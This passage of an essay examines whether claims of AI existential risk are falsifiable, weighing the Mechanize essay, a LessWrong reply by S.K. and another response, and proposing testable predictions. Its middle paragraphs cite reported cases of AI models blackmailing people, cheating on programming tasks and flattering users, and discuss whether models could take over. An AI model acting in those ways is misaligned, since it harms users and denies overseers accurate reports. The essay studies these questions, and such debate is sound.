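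*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., goes through the Mechanize Work essay point by point. His main answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If so, we shouldn't expect to see attempts yet, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

As with the quiet valleys, how strongly a clean record counts against hostile goals depends on how likely such goals were to show by now. If the chance was 90 per cent, the record divides the odds of hostile goals by ten, but if S.K. is right and the chance is close to zero, the odds hardly change. In that case, the good behaviour of today's models doesn't refute the theory, but critics of their makers can't cite it as support either. Much of the dispute about falsifiability is over the size of this chance, and neither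 side gives a figure.

The cookie example has a similar gap. We trust the colleague because people have shared food at work countless times and almost never poisoned it. We have no comparable record for machines more powerful than we are.

The two sides disagree about what the existing evidence shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, and say that these look like alien drives. Barnett and colleagues say that these behaviors are very human. S.K. responds by citing one OpenAI model's fondness for spirals, which is harder to find in people. Both theories are vague enough to fit most of the list, because nobody said beforehand which behaviors would count as alien.

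*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, says that each camp puts the burden of proof on the other. Optimists say that people have always made technology safe by testing and fixing it, so pessimists must show why AI is different. Pessimists say that building something more powerful than all of humanity is obviously dangerous, so optimists must show that it is safe. The response suggests that much of the disagreement probably comes from different priors, and asks the safety community for claims that people can verify. Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on questions that are still open.

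An unproven thesis can still justify precautions, as the sum with the 5 units showed, so pessimists don't need to prove that catastrophe is coming. They do need to give some reason to think it likely enough to matter. Optimists need evidence too, because "testing and fixing will be enough" is a prediction that could fail. Both could start by predicting what will happen as models improve. If developers keep fixing the faults they find, optimists should expect serious new faults to become rarer with each generation. Pessimists could predict the opposite, or at least say at what stage they expect the trend to reverse.

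### What a claimant should state

Suppose an employee believes that the program which sorts a bank's letters can also recognise forged signatures, although nobody has ever asked it to. She could make this worth a manager's time by stating four things:

1. *The ability.* Shown one signature, the program can say correctly nine times out of ten whether it is genuine.
2. *The mechanism.* It has compared every letter with the customer's earlier ones in order to file it, so it has had plenty of chances to learn what each signature looks like.
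3. *What we would observe.* Given 20 new signatures, each equally likely to be forged or genuine, it will get at least 16 right.
4. *What would count against it.* If it gets 15 or fewer right, she will become much less confident.

A program that guesses would get 16 or more right about 0.6 per cent of the time, and one with the claimed ability about 96 per cent of the time. Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by about 160, and failing divides them by about 23. Unlike the owner of Sagan's dragon, she has to state all this before the test.

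Once she has done so, the manager has to answer her. He can run the test or explain why the idea is too unlikely to be worth twenty signatures, but he can no longer dismiss it by saying that she hasn't proved it. Someone who believes in a thinking stalagmite can put him in the same position by naming one thing the stalagmite can do.
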